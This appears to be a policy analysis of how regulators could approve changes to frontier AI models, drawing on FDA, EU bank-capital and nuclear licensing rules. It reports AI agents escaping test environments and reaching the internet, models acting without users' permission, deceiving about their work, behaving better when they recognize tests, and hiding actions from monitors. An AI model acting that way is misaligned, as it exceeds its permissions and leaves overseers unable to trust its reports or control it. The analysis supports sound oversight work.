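| 200 secret cyberattack tasks, which the regulator runs, with 100 attempts at each | Solves 20 | Solves no more than 25 |
| 20,000 dangerous requests, with all safeguards on | Answers 400 | Answers no more than 480 |
| 5,000 simulated work sessions that offer chances to exceed its permissions | Exceeds them in 2 | Exceeds them in no more than 5 |
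| 1,000 ordinary tasks that the approved version completed | Completes 1,000 | Completes at least 980 |
| 40 tests of other abilities, from chemistry to persuasion | Scores on file | No score more than 10 percentage points higher |

If an update fails, the developer records the result and doesn't release the update. It may train a replacement, but it gets only three attempts a month. On the day of each release, it sends the regulator the results of every attempt.

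The stop rule suspends the plan if all three attempts in a month fail, if a released version turns out to have exceeded a limit, or if any version gets out of the test environment. The developer must then tell the regulator within 24 hours and go back to the last version known to be safe. It may not release another update until the regulator agrees. The plan ends after a year, or earlier if the developer reaches the compute limit or changes the underlying model.

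In March, say, an update solves 21 cyberattack tasks, answers 415 dangerous requests and passes every other test, so the developer releases it without asking for permission. In April, the first attempt answers 510 dangerous requests and fails, but the developer releases a second, which answers 430. In May, an update meant to improve debugging solves 33 cyberattack tasks, so it can't be released under the plan. The developer can discard it or apply for permission to release it.

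All the pass marks are relative to the approved version, not the previous update. The limit on attempts matters because test results depend partly on luck. If an unsafe update has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt, the developer has a 27% chance of getting one through in three independent attempts and a 65% chance in ten.

The test of ordinary tasks is meant to catch new errors that an average can hide. An update that fixes 5% of tasks and breaks 4% looks like a small improvement, but people who relied on the broken ones may not notice in time. Ferrario and Hatherley discuss *update compatibility*, or limiting updates so that a system keeps behaving as before where its users depend on it. They also point out that a doctor treating an emergency has no time to read about the latest update, so telling users about a change isn't always enough.

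### Whether developers can describe the changes

Before starting a post-training update, developers can describe which data they will use, how they will score the model's attempts and roughly how much computation they will need. Predicting how the finished model will behave is much harder, especially in reinforcement learning, where the developer chooses the tasks and the scoring but the model can learn any method that scores well.

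This is less of a problem for the lung software, which only looks for tumors. Retraining may make it better or worse at that task, but won't give it unrelated abilities such as writing computer programs. The FDA's requirement to stay within the intended use therefore rules out most unexpected changes, but it would rule out very few for a general-purpose assistant, whose intended use covers almost anything a customer might ask for.

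The FDA's caution about new indications is probably the better guide. A model that learns to do something new is more like a device with a new medical purpose than one retrained on more scans. By that standard, a plan could cover updates that adjust what the model already does, such as its tone, its accuracy in Portuguese or its refusals, but training aimed at a new ability would need separate approval.

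One update can do both. Better debugging also helps a model find flaws that an attacker could use, as in the May example. The cyberattack test can catch that effect because people already expect it. The 40 broader tests in the specimen plan are meant to catch unexpected effects, but they can only measure abilities that somebody thought to include.

### What repeated training runs show

Approving a plan also means trusting a training procedure that the developer will run again. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) tested how reliable such reruns are on the task of detecting made-up answers. They combined nine language models with four amounts of training data and ran each of the 36 combinations 59 times, for 2,124 runs.

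In one combination, most runs scored about 97%, but roughly one in five missed the required score, and several did little better than guessing. The runs differed only in their random seed, which affects things like which examples the model sees and their order. The average was still above the required score, so checking only the average would have missed the failures. In another experiment, a procedure that never failed on one task failed in most runs when the researchers adapted it to a related task.

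A regulator therefore learns little from one successful update, and not much more from a year of them. Even if twelve updates in a row pass, and all twelve come from the same procedure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, because

(1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.05

A procedure that failed 22% of the time would still produce twelve passes in a row about once in 20 tries. Ruling out a failure rate above about 5% with the same confidence would take 59 passes in a row. Frontier developers can't afford to repeat a large update 59 times, so the regulator should require tests of the exact version that the developer will release. Those tests shouldn't be lighter because an earlier update passed.

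The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion weights, and a frontier model may be more or less stable. But developers train small models of this kind as filters and monitors, so the results apply fairly directly to safeguards. Choi and colleagues warn that a failed detector may flag nothing, which looks the same as when there is nothing to find. A plan that lets a developer retrain its filters should require the developer to test every new version with planted attacks.

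### Whether the tests would catch the harm

Pass marks can't prevent harm that happens during the tests, as it did in the intrusions of July 2026. The regulator would therefore have to approve the test environment before approving the plan.

The plan can also fail if a model recognizes that it is in a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Suppose an update leads the coding assistant to exceed its permissions in 1% of real sessions. If it behaved the same way in the 5,000 simulated sessions, it would do so about 50 times and fail by a wide margin. But if it recognizes 95% of the simulations and behaves well in those, the expected number of violations falls to

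5,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 2.5

The update would probably pass, since the limit is five. Over a million real sessions, it would exceed its permissions about 10,000 times. Running more simulations of the same kind wouldn't help, because the measured rate would stay at 0.05%.

The FDA's precautions don't address the risk that a model will behave differently when it recognizes a test. Keeping test scans out of the training data stops the lung software from memorizing the answers, and there is no reason to expect that software to treat a test scan differently from a patient's scan. But a capable assistant may notice that the company in a simulation doesn't exist or that a password has been left where it is unusually easy to find.

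Developers could make the simulations more realistic by building them from records of real work. They could also keep measuring after release, as the FDA expects device manufacturers to do. In the example, a check of 10,000 real sessions would find about 100 violations, compared with the five expected from the simulations. A gap that large should trigger the stop rule. However, the check depends on a monitor that can recognize the violations, and some will already have happened by the time the rule takes effect.

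Approving a plan of changes in advance is reasonable when early failures do limited damage and the developer can withdraw the update quickly. An assistant that sometimes edits the wrong file in a customer's project meets both conditions. A model that works on its own successor or has access to a laboratory may not, because its first failure could be the one the regulator was trying to prevent.

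## Requiring a supervisor's permission for each material change

A company that wants to make a change its plan doesn't cover usually has to ask the regulator to approve that change individually. Many large European banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they must hold, and for more than a decade EU law has required them to get permission before making material changes to those models. Reviews became so slow that in 2026 the authorities moved to loosen the system. They want to classify fewer changes as material, and they now let banks make many of the changes that are still material before the full review.

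### How a model sets a bank's capital

A bank's capital is the money, mostly from shareholders and past profits, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors set the required amount as a percentage of the bank's *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which risky loans count more than safe ones. A €100,000 mortgage with a risk weight of 20% adds €20,000 to the total. For the large banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, requirements and guidance averaged 15.6% of risk-weighted assets in 2025, according to the ECB's annual report. At that rate, the bank needs about €3,100 of capital for the mortgage.

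A bank can calculate its required capital using standard risk weights or, with its supervisor's permission, its own model, which estimates how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would lose if they did. Lower estimates reduce the capital it must hold, which usually makes lending more profitable. The bank therefore has a financial interest in a model that produces low estimates, much as an AI developer has an interest in tests that show little risk.

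### Which changes need permission

The bank classifies each change itself, under rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014). There are three classes:

- The bank needs permission for a material change.
- It must announce some lesser changes at least two months in advance, which gives the supervisor time to object that a change is really material.
- It reports all other changes afterwards, at least once a year.

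A change is material if it appears on a list of important types of change, such as a new definition of default. It is also material if it cuts risk-weighted assets by at least 1.5% for the whole banking group, or at least 15% for the loans the model covers. A cut of 5% for those loans requires advance notice. If a bank is unsure which class a change belongs to, it must choose the stricter one.

Suppose a bank has €200 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit risk, of which €40 billion come from its mortgage model. It wants to update the model without changing the loans, and none of the updates it is considering is on the list.

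| Mortgage risk-weighted assets after the update | Cut for the mortgages | Cut for the whole bank | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| €39 billion | 2.5% | 0.5% | Report it afterwards |
| €37.5 billion | 6.25% | 1.25% | Give two months' notice |
| €36 billion | 10% | 2% | Get permission |

The third update would reduce the bank's required capital by about €624 million (15.6% of €4 billion). It needs permission because it exceeds the 1.5% threshold, although it is well below the 15% one. The 1.5% threshold is stricter for any model that accounts for more than a tenth of the bank's total. An AI rule could similarly combine one threshold for the change in a model's own risk with another for the effect on everyone who uses it.

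These thresholds apply only to decreases. A bank can raise its capital requirement by 20% without reaching any of them, which is sensible because the supervisor mainly worries about banks holding too little capital. But the list of important changes includes those that raise the requirement as well as those that lower it.

### What the 2026 standards would change

In March 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, published a revision that still needed the Commission's endorsement. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) keep the three percentages but shorten the list of changes that are material whatever their size. A bank that adds a new factor to its model, or cleans up its data and recalibrates, would generally only have to give advance notice unless the change breached a threshold.

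Fundamental redesigns would still need permission. A bank would need it to replace a simple linear formula with a neural network even if its capital didn't change, because the new model would be harder to interpret and challenge. The EBA also points out that the effects of a redesign may appear only at another stage of the business cycle, so they may not show up in current figures. An AI regulator should likewise require permission for fundamental redesigns, even when they don't change measured results. Switching to a model whose reasoning the developer's monitors could no longer read might leave test scores unchanged but make later misbehavior much harder to detect.

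The EBA considered relying on the percentages alone, but about 70% of the material changes of the previous three years would then no longer have counted as material, which it thought was too many. It also considered lower thresholds, but expected these to catch mostly harmless changes. Finally, it considered requiring permission only when a change was both on the list and above a threshold. It rejected this because a bank could then make a large cut in its capital without permission if the change didn't fit any item on the list.

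A separate test applies when a bank extends a model to new loans. The bank needs permission unless it can show that the model's data are representative of those loans. Even then, it needs permission if the new loans would add 15% or more to the risk-weighted assets that the model covers. Extending a model in this way resembles giving an approved AI model to a new group of users. The model hasn't changed, but the evidence behind it may not apply to the new users.

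The 2014 regulation already forbade banks to split one material change into smaller ones, and the draft tightens this rule by counting changes made at the same time, or of the same nature, as one. A bank may still split a change that takes more than a year if it notifies the supervisor of a phased plan. It can also avoid needing approval by making two different kinds of change in different months. The bank in the example could cut its mortgage figure from €40 billion to €38 billion with one kind of change in March, then to €36 billion with another in September, and each step would require only notice. The supervisor could object, but the thresholds would not require the bank to seek permission.

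A simplification in the draft creates another gap. When a change affects several models, the draft compares its effect on each model separately with the 1.5% threshold. Suppose a bank with a total of €200 billion has three models of €40 billion each, and one change cuts each model's figure by €2.8 billion. Each cut is 1.4% of the bank's total and 7% of the model's own figure, so each requires only advance notice, although together they reduce the total by 4.2%. An AI developer that updates a filter shared by ten products should have to add up the effects on all ten.

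Banks would also set some thresholds themselves. A change that "fundamentally" alters how the model ranks borrowers needs permission, but each bank decides how to measure the alteration and how large it must be to count as fundamental. Letting developers define "substantially modified" has the same weakness, but it does less harm with banks because the fixed percentages still apply.

The draft handles changes to the bank's internal checks better. The bank must give notice before it drops a test of the model or lowers a test's pass mark, but it can report stricter tests afterwards. The same rule would suit changes to AI safety policies.

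### How the approval system performed

The ECB launched 77 investigations of internal models in 2025. Banks' requests triggered more than 90% of them, and the ECB started about 5% on its own initiative. Specialists were mostly examining the models that banks wanted to change, when they could have been looking for the most dangerous ones. The EBA acknowledges that banks' requests had been "driving the supervisory agenda" and had limited supervisors' ability to investigate emerging risks.

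Some approvals took several years, according to industry responses to the EBA. Thiele's *Less & Faster IRB Model Changes* gives waits of 12 to 18 months or more, though this is a consultancy's figure. Supervisors didn't cause all of the delay, since the EBA says that banks' own systems weren't always ready.

While a bank waited for approval, it had to calculate its capital with the old model and keep the new one ready. Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks capital risk model changes* reports that this could last for long periods. A bank that finished a second improvement before the first was decided could have three versions to maintain.

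The delays also held up repairs. Banks asked the EBA to exempt changes that a supervisor had ordered, and it refused. The refusal is defensible because a repair can introduce a new fault, but it means a bank can spend months using a model that both it and its supervisor know is deficient. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could have to wait for permission to close a security hole.

Still, the reviews weren't a formality. Investigations in 2025 produced an average of 16 findings each, almost half of them high severity. These figures don't measure how far the models misstated capital, and many findings concerned documentation and procedures. But they suggest that banks weren't simply submitting sound models for routine approval.

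Frontier AI would strain this kind of system more. Credit risk isn't supposed to change quickly, so the EBA expects even machine-learning models of it to need few updates. AI developers may update a model every month. If reviews took 12 to 18 months, the regulator would often rule on a version the developer had already replaced, and each further material update would lengthen the queue.

### The ECB's faster route

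Since October 1, 2026, a bank has been able to start using a materially changed credit-risk model shortly after submitting a complete application. Under the terms the ECB (2026) announced, one of the bank's internal control functions must credibly confirm that the model complies with the rules, and the bank must be ready to use it. The ECB still grants permission first, but it can postpone the detailed examination, and a material change no longer automatically leads to an on-site investigation.

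Until the ECB has investigated on site, a new model can't lower the bank's risk weights below 98% of their current level, and extending a model to new loans can't lower them at all. In sensitive cases, the ECB can still make the bank wait for the investigation before making the change.

The example bank's update would cut its mortgage figure from €40 billion to €36 billion, freeing €624 million of capital. Under the floor, the figure can fall only to €39.2 billion, which frees about €125 million. If the ECB later decides that €40 billion was right, the bank will have been short by €125 million, or 0.4% of the €31.2 billion it would need for all its credit risk at the average rate. The bank can then go back to the old weights and make up the difference.

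However, the floor limits only the error that the change adds. If the correct figure was €44 billion all along, the old model was already wrong and the floor does nothing about it. The meaning of "current" also matters. If a bank made five changes before any investigation and each floor started from the previous one, the weights could fall by almost 10%, because

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

An AI regulator that adopted interim limits should tie them to the last version it had fully reviewed.

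The reform relies heavily on banks' internal checks, and the ECB's findings give some reason to worry about them. Validation, a bank's independent testing of its models, was one of the three areas with the most findings in 2025. KPMG expects the ECB to want a substantive review from the bank, not just a signature. It also warns that banks with persistent weaknesses may not benefit from the faster route, and that the ECB hasn't clearly defined "sensitive cases". Banks have a reason to check properly beforehand, because a later investigation could force them to reverse a change.

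The ECB adopted this arrangement after reviewing banks' models. The ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* describes 200 on-site investigations of models at 65 banks between 2016 and 2021, and credits them with making the models more consistent. Standing teams of supervisors already follow each of these banks. An AI regulator that trusted developers' internal sign-off from its first day would have neither a prior review nor standing teams.

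The new procedure is too recent to have a record. It will be worth tracking how many changes the ECB reverses and how long the floors last. A floor can be lifted only after an on-site investigation, so some of the waiting may now happen after a change instead of before it. That is better for a bank that urgently needs to repair a model, but if investigations still take years, a temporary floor could last longer than the model it applies to.

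### The American guidance

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies publish guidance on managing model risk that relies on banks to validate their own models. It covers many kinds of model, not only those that determine capital. The first version, from 2011, called for a review of each model at least once a year and gave detailed advice on keeping reviewers independent. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains how an April 2026 revision loosened the guidance. The revision sets no schedule for validation, gives less advice on independence, and is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

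Supervisors won't criticize banks merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is much weaker than the binding rule that governs self-assessment at American nuclear plants.

The revision also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring formula but not an AI agent that handles loan applications. Sullivan & Cromwell stress that banks must still manage such tools under their general risk controls, and the agencies planned to ask for public comments on the subject. The omission is understandable, since detailed advice on agents might be out of date within months, but it means that American bank supervisors don't yet have a method an AI regulator could borrow for validating the systems it would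 be most concerned about.

The guidance is more useful on how to rank models by importance. The ranking depends on a model's purpose and on how much of the bank's business relies on its output. An AI regulator could do the same, and scrutinize a given update more closely in a model that runs hospital software than in one that suggests recipes.

### What could serve as a floor for AI

Restricted access is probably the closest equivalent. A developer could release a new version after internal sign-off, but only to a small group of vetted users until the regulator finished its review. It could also limit the new version to the old version's tools and permissions, or send any request about cyberattacks or biology to the old version. Each restriction would withhold part of the benefit of the change, as the floor does, and give the developer a reason to submit good evidence quickly.

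The restriction would have to matter to the developer, though. If most of the money from a new model came from internal use, limiting outside customers' access would cost the developer little and leave the more dangerous use unrestricted. The limit therefore has to apply to whatever the change makes riskier.

There is a deeper difference. The banking floor limits how much capital a wrong model can release, whereas restricted access mostly limits how many chances a model has to do harm. Suppose a new version causes a serious intrusion once in every 10 million sessions. With 20 million sessions a day, a 60-day review would bring about 120 intrusions. Restricting the version to 1% of those sessions would cut the expected number to 1.2, but the chance of at least one would still be

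1 − e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.70

if the intrusions were independent. That is a large improvement if each intrusion does limited damage. It is very little comfort if one could shut down a power grid.

Some harms would come too early for any interim limit to help, as the table illustrates.

| Harm from the new version | Possible limit until review ends | When the limit comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| More errors in ordinary work | Release to a few customers, who can switch back | Rarely, unless nobody notices the errors |
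| Customers use it for cyberattacks | Vetted users only, with the old version answering risky requests | Once an attack has succeeded |
| It exceeds its permissions inside the company | The old version's permissions, and no access to training systems | Once it has copied itself elsewhere or tampered with its successor |
| It helps someone make a biological weapon | No outside access to that ability | Once one malicious person has the instructions |
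| Someone steals the weights | None, except stronger security | As soon as the thief has a copy |

Even under the first row, the developer must keep the old version ready, a burden the ECB wanted to spare banks. AI developers shouldn't get the same relief. A bank can correct a shortfall by holding more capital, but an AI developer that finds a fault in the new version may have nothing safe to switch back to unless the old one still runs.

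A fast route could therefore cover most updates to a hosted model, provided that the limits on it hold during the review. It shouldn't cover changes whose first failure could be catastrophic. A law should name those changes rather than leave someone to judge later which cases are sensitive, and the regulator has to finish reviewing them before they take effect, even if the wait is long.

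## Granting permission in stages and with conditions

Some changes are too dangerous to make before a review, but much of the evidence for judging them appears only once work has begun. A regulator can therefore divide the work into stages. It permits the first stage, attaches conditions and sets a hold point before the next. American drug trials and British nuclear sites have long worked this way, but they differ on what happens if the regulator doesn't answer.

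### Drug trials and the clinical hold

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it files an *investigational new drug application* with the FDA. This contains the results of animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug and a plan for the first trial. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days of receiving the application, the trial may begin without explicit approval.

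The FDA objects by imposing a *clinical hold*, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one under way. It can do so if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the researchers aren't qualified, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. The last ground would be especially useful for AI, because the regulator could object without proving that a system was dangerous. While a trial is on hold, the company can't give the drug to new volunteers and must generally stop giving it to existing ones, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

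Once the FDA has put a trial on hold, the trial can't resume until the agency gives permission. The FDA is supposed to reply within 30 days after the company answers its objections, but the hold stays in place if the reply is late. So although an overworked FDA might let a doubtful trial begin by missing a deadline, it can't restart a suspended one that way.

The FDA's 30-day wait applies only to the first such application, although *Certified Safe* describes the FDA as approving each phase of trials through one. To add or change a trial later, a company sends the FDA the new plan and may begin once an independent ethics board has approved it. Requiring the board's approval makes it less risky to treat the FDA's silence as permission. The first trials are also small, usually with 20 to 80 volunteers. An AI regulator could let small training experiments begin in the same way, but a highly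 capable model might escape during its first test, and permission by default after 30 days would be a poor safeguard against that.

### Hold points at British nuclear sites

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each nuclear site license. Condition 22 covers modifications to existing plant. The operator must grade each modification by its safety significance and, where appropriate, divide it into stages. ONR can require the operator to get its consent before starting a modification or moving from one stage to the next. It can also order the operator to stop work and not restart without its consent.

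Operators write their own procedures for grading modifications, but ONR can require its approval for any part of them, and the operator then can't change that part without further approval. The highest grade typically covers modifications that could have serious radiological consequences if badly designed or carried out, and these need ONR's formal agreement. The operator's own reviewers handle most of the others.

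This way of grading avoids one of the problems at San Onofre, where the owner's trust in its design shaped its assessment of the risk. A British operator has to ask what would happen if the design were wrong. Likewise, an AI developer should grade a new monitoring program by the damage it would allow if it failed, however good the developer thinks it is.

Suppose an operator wants to replace the controls for a reactor's emergency cooling pumps. It could install the new controls beside the old ones, test them while the reactor is shut down, and then connect them and restart. ONR might set a hold point before the restart and ask for the test report. The reactor would then stay off until ONR agreed to the restart, however long that took. The operator can make minor modifications that don't need ONR's agreement without waiting for a reply.

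At a hold point for frontier AI, an agency's silence should probably count as a refusal too. A slow agency could then stop a company's work without ever giving a reason. To reduce this risk, a law could require the agency to answer by a fixed date and let the developer appeal if it doesn't, without treating a missed deadline as consent.

### The stages of "Certified Safe"

*Certified Safe* contains the most detailed staged scheme for AI. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration with authority over any model that a company plans to train on more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning. The agency could also choose to regulate slightly smaller models with unusual designs. A company needs the agency's approval to enter each new phase, so it must wait if the agency hasn't responded.

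The company first consults the agency informally and reports how much compute it plans to use. For most projects above the threshold, the agency then appoints a board of its own officials and independent machine-learning experts. The board decides how closely to examine the project, based partly on the company's experience and how novel the design is.

The company then applies for a *training authorization*. The application has five parts:

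- the model's design, its training data and how the company plans to deploy it;
- a timeline that states how much compute each kind of training will use;
- forecasts of the model's test scores at checkpoints during training, each with a tolerance range;
- safety measures for the training period, strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast;
- data centers secure enough to resist the attackers that the model is likely to attract.

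The forecasts get the most scrutiny, and the agency is unlikely to authorize training if it can't verify that they are reasonable. Once training starts, the company has to test the model at each checkpoint and compare the scores with the forecasts. If the company predicted that the half-trained model would solve 30% of a set of cyberattack tasks, give or take ten percentage points, and the model solves 55%, the company must revise its later forecasts. If the new forecasts are much higher, it must strengthen its security and safety measures to match. The board can pause training if it wouldn't have authorized the run on the new forecasts. One example in the scheme is a model that already equals the best in the world a third of the way through its training.

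The author argues that companies would have reason to forecast accurately, because overestimating would make them pay for unnecessary security and underestimating could lead to a pause. But a company could avoid a surprise by giving very wide ranges. The scheme may accept these for novel models if the company narrows them as training proceeds. The agency could discourage wide ranges by basing security requirements on the top of the range.

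While the model trains, the agency writes a *certification basis*, the list of requirements the model must meet before release, and the company plans tests for each one. The idea comes from aviation, where requirements can be as precise as emergency lights having to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. For AI, the list would vary with the planned deployment and would cover harms such as bias and misinformation as well as catastrophes. Writing the list during training saves time, but the agency would have to be able to add to it if the finished model could do something nobody expected.

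After training, the company runs the tests, and the agency verifies the results and checks them against the list. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a *model deployment card*, which states the conditions under which the company may deploy the model. It also issues instructions for continued safety, which specify the safety and security measures the company must maintain after release.

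The card is a conditional permit, and it could also serve as the approved baseline for later changes. But the scheme regulates the model, not the systems that companies build around it. A developer could therefore add tools or permissions without approval unless the card listed the approved ones.

### Its five problems, two years later

The first problem the author names is *unsanctioned deployment*, such as a company secretly using a model internally before the agency approves it. The events of 2026 suggest that companies not knowing what their models are doing may be as big a problem as cheating. After the July intrusions, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Because a company can't report a breach it hasn't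 noticed, a permit should require detailed records of what models do, even during tests, and give the regulator access to them.

The agency would also need a *complete and specific list of requirements*. Developers have become more specific about a few of these. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the newer model was more deceptive about what it had done and more willing to proceed with a task without the user's permission. A certification basis could reasonably include limits on both behaviors. But the reported findings only compare the model with an earlier one, while certification requires a fixed standard, and nobody has shown how much deception is safe.

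There has been some progress on the third problem, *designing reliable tests*. OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. The test is realistic because it uses a real failure, but it is also easy because OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong. It also doesn't help with models that recognize a test and behave better during it.

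The *compute threshold*, the fourth problem, looks weaker than it did in 2024. No existing model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP when the threshold was proposed. OpenAI's own monitoring rules now depend on capability, and apply to models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman have gone further and proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. To measure capability, OpenAI favors combining other tests with *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published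 scores, which come from its internal code. A compute threshold is still easier to put in a law than a capability threshold.

Finally, the author worries that the process would *slow American companies down too much*. Since then, some have chosen to accept considerable delays. InfoCom reports that Anthropic put off pre-training new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said had nothing to do with any security incident. This makes it harder to argue that a review of a few weeks would be ruinous, although a company can choose the timing of its own delays but not of a regulator's.

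Frequent releases are a more serious difficulty. The scheme assumes a new generation of models every one or two years, but OpenAI was considering a successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing it. No board could take every such version through all five phases. The full process would have to be reserved for new pre-training runs and unusually risky changes, with most updates covered by a plan approved in advance.

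### The training pauses of 2026

Immediately after the July intrusions, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from doing any work in its research clusters that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided, one type of work at a time, what could safely resume. On August 18, the company disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It attributed this pause to the intrusions and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety policy.

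OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold at that point, while it used smaller runs to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. This was a sensible use of a hold point because it produced evidence about the dangerous stage at lower risk. However, OpenAI set the hold, gathered the evidence and judged the result itself, and its announcement gave no criteria for passing. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*, but outsiders couldn't tell what result would have kept the run on hold.

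The September pause followed a new incident in which a model in training exploited a network error to reach the live internet. According to Business Today, OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company paused training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to attack its defenses. The agents escaped from their test environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause.

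OpenAI's grounds for resuming training were fairly modest. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This leaves open whether agents could do it with effort. Outsiders had little chance to check before training resumed. On October 9, OpenAI was still finalizing its contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported on a pilot review they had done earlier in the year, which found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had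 fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

Anthropic took a narrower approach. In mid-August it said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyberattack evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practices tasks. The two statements are compatible because a company can pause the riskiest training and continue the rest.

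A narrow hold is less disruptive and may be better targeted, but it relies on the company to identify the dangerous environments, a judgment Anthropic made itself. In October it agreed to give METR staff much the same access as its own employees, although Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the access excludes information about the models' designs. The access came too late for METR to check the August decision as it was being made.

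### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On September 28, during its second pause, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the documentation would ideally be a safety case, but calls that an aspiration. The company doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

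Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding the model for cheating during training, contain it in secure test environments, and monitor what it does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or public deployment. The guidelines also suggest tracking whether a model recognizes that it is in a test, and setting a threshold at which this recognition would block further progress.

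卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how approval would work. An employee outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the claims. The company must also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

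The dissenting report is a good idea because it gives senior leaders a critical view of the case before they decide. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. Dissent also depends on staff feeling safe to object. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had raised concerns about new model designs. The company says they mishandled sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part in the firings. The researchers dispute this. Whoever is right, staff may now be more reluctant to take a disagreement outside the company.

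The guidelines are stronger on unanswered alerts. Under OpenAI's August rule, staff were supposed to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious security alert within 30 minutes. Under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. In November, the company announced Control Room, a system that authorizes each research job before a model can produce any output for it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every job involving AI agents must be linked to an approved safety case. Once somebody decides to stop a job, the system cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job stops.

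A regulator could use the same mechanism to enforce a hold point. If the permit for a training run expired on a set date, the software would not continue the run without a new one. The regulator would still need to confirm that all the developer's computers were connected to the system, and that nobody at the company could issue a permit alone.

By mid-November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says an internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The stages resemble those of *Certified Safe*, but none requires a decision from anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation.

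### Which conditions an outsider can verify

A conditional permit depends on the regulator being able to tell whether the company is complying with it. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists information a company could disclose before a large training run, including the start and end dates, the expected compute, a description of the data, the expected capabilities and how the company will monitor progress. The regulator could fairly easily check the dates and compute afterwards against computer records, but the expected capabilities are only a forecast until the model exists.

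The table sorts some possible permit conditions. It assumes that the law gives outside inspectors access to the company's records and systems.

| Condition | Can inspectors verify it now? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| The run uses no more than the permitted compute | Mostly | Chip records and electricity use, though a company could hide work in an undeclared data center |
| Only listed staff and systems can use the model | Mostly | Account and network records |
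| The model scored below a limit on a given test | Yes | Inspectors repeat the test on the same weights file |
| Training stopped at the hold point | Yes, for known data centers | Job records that the company can't edit |
| The model can't reach the internet | In part | Inspectors can find a way out, but can't prove that none exists |
| The monitor catches dangerous behavior | In part | Planted attacks measure known kinds of behavior only |
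| The model behaves as well in use as in tests | No | It may recognize the tests |
| The model won't gain a dangerous ability before the next checkpoint | No | Nobody can forecast this reliably |

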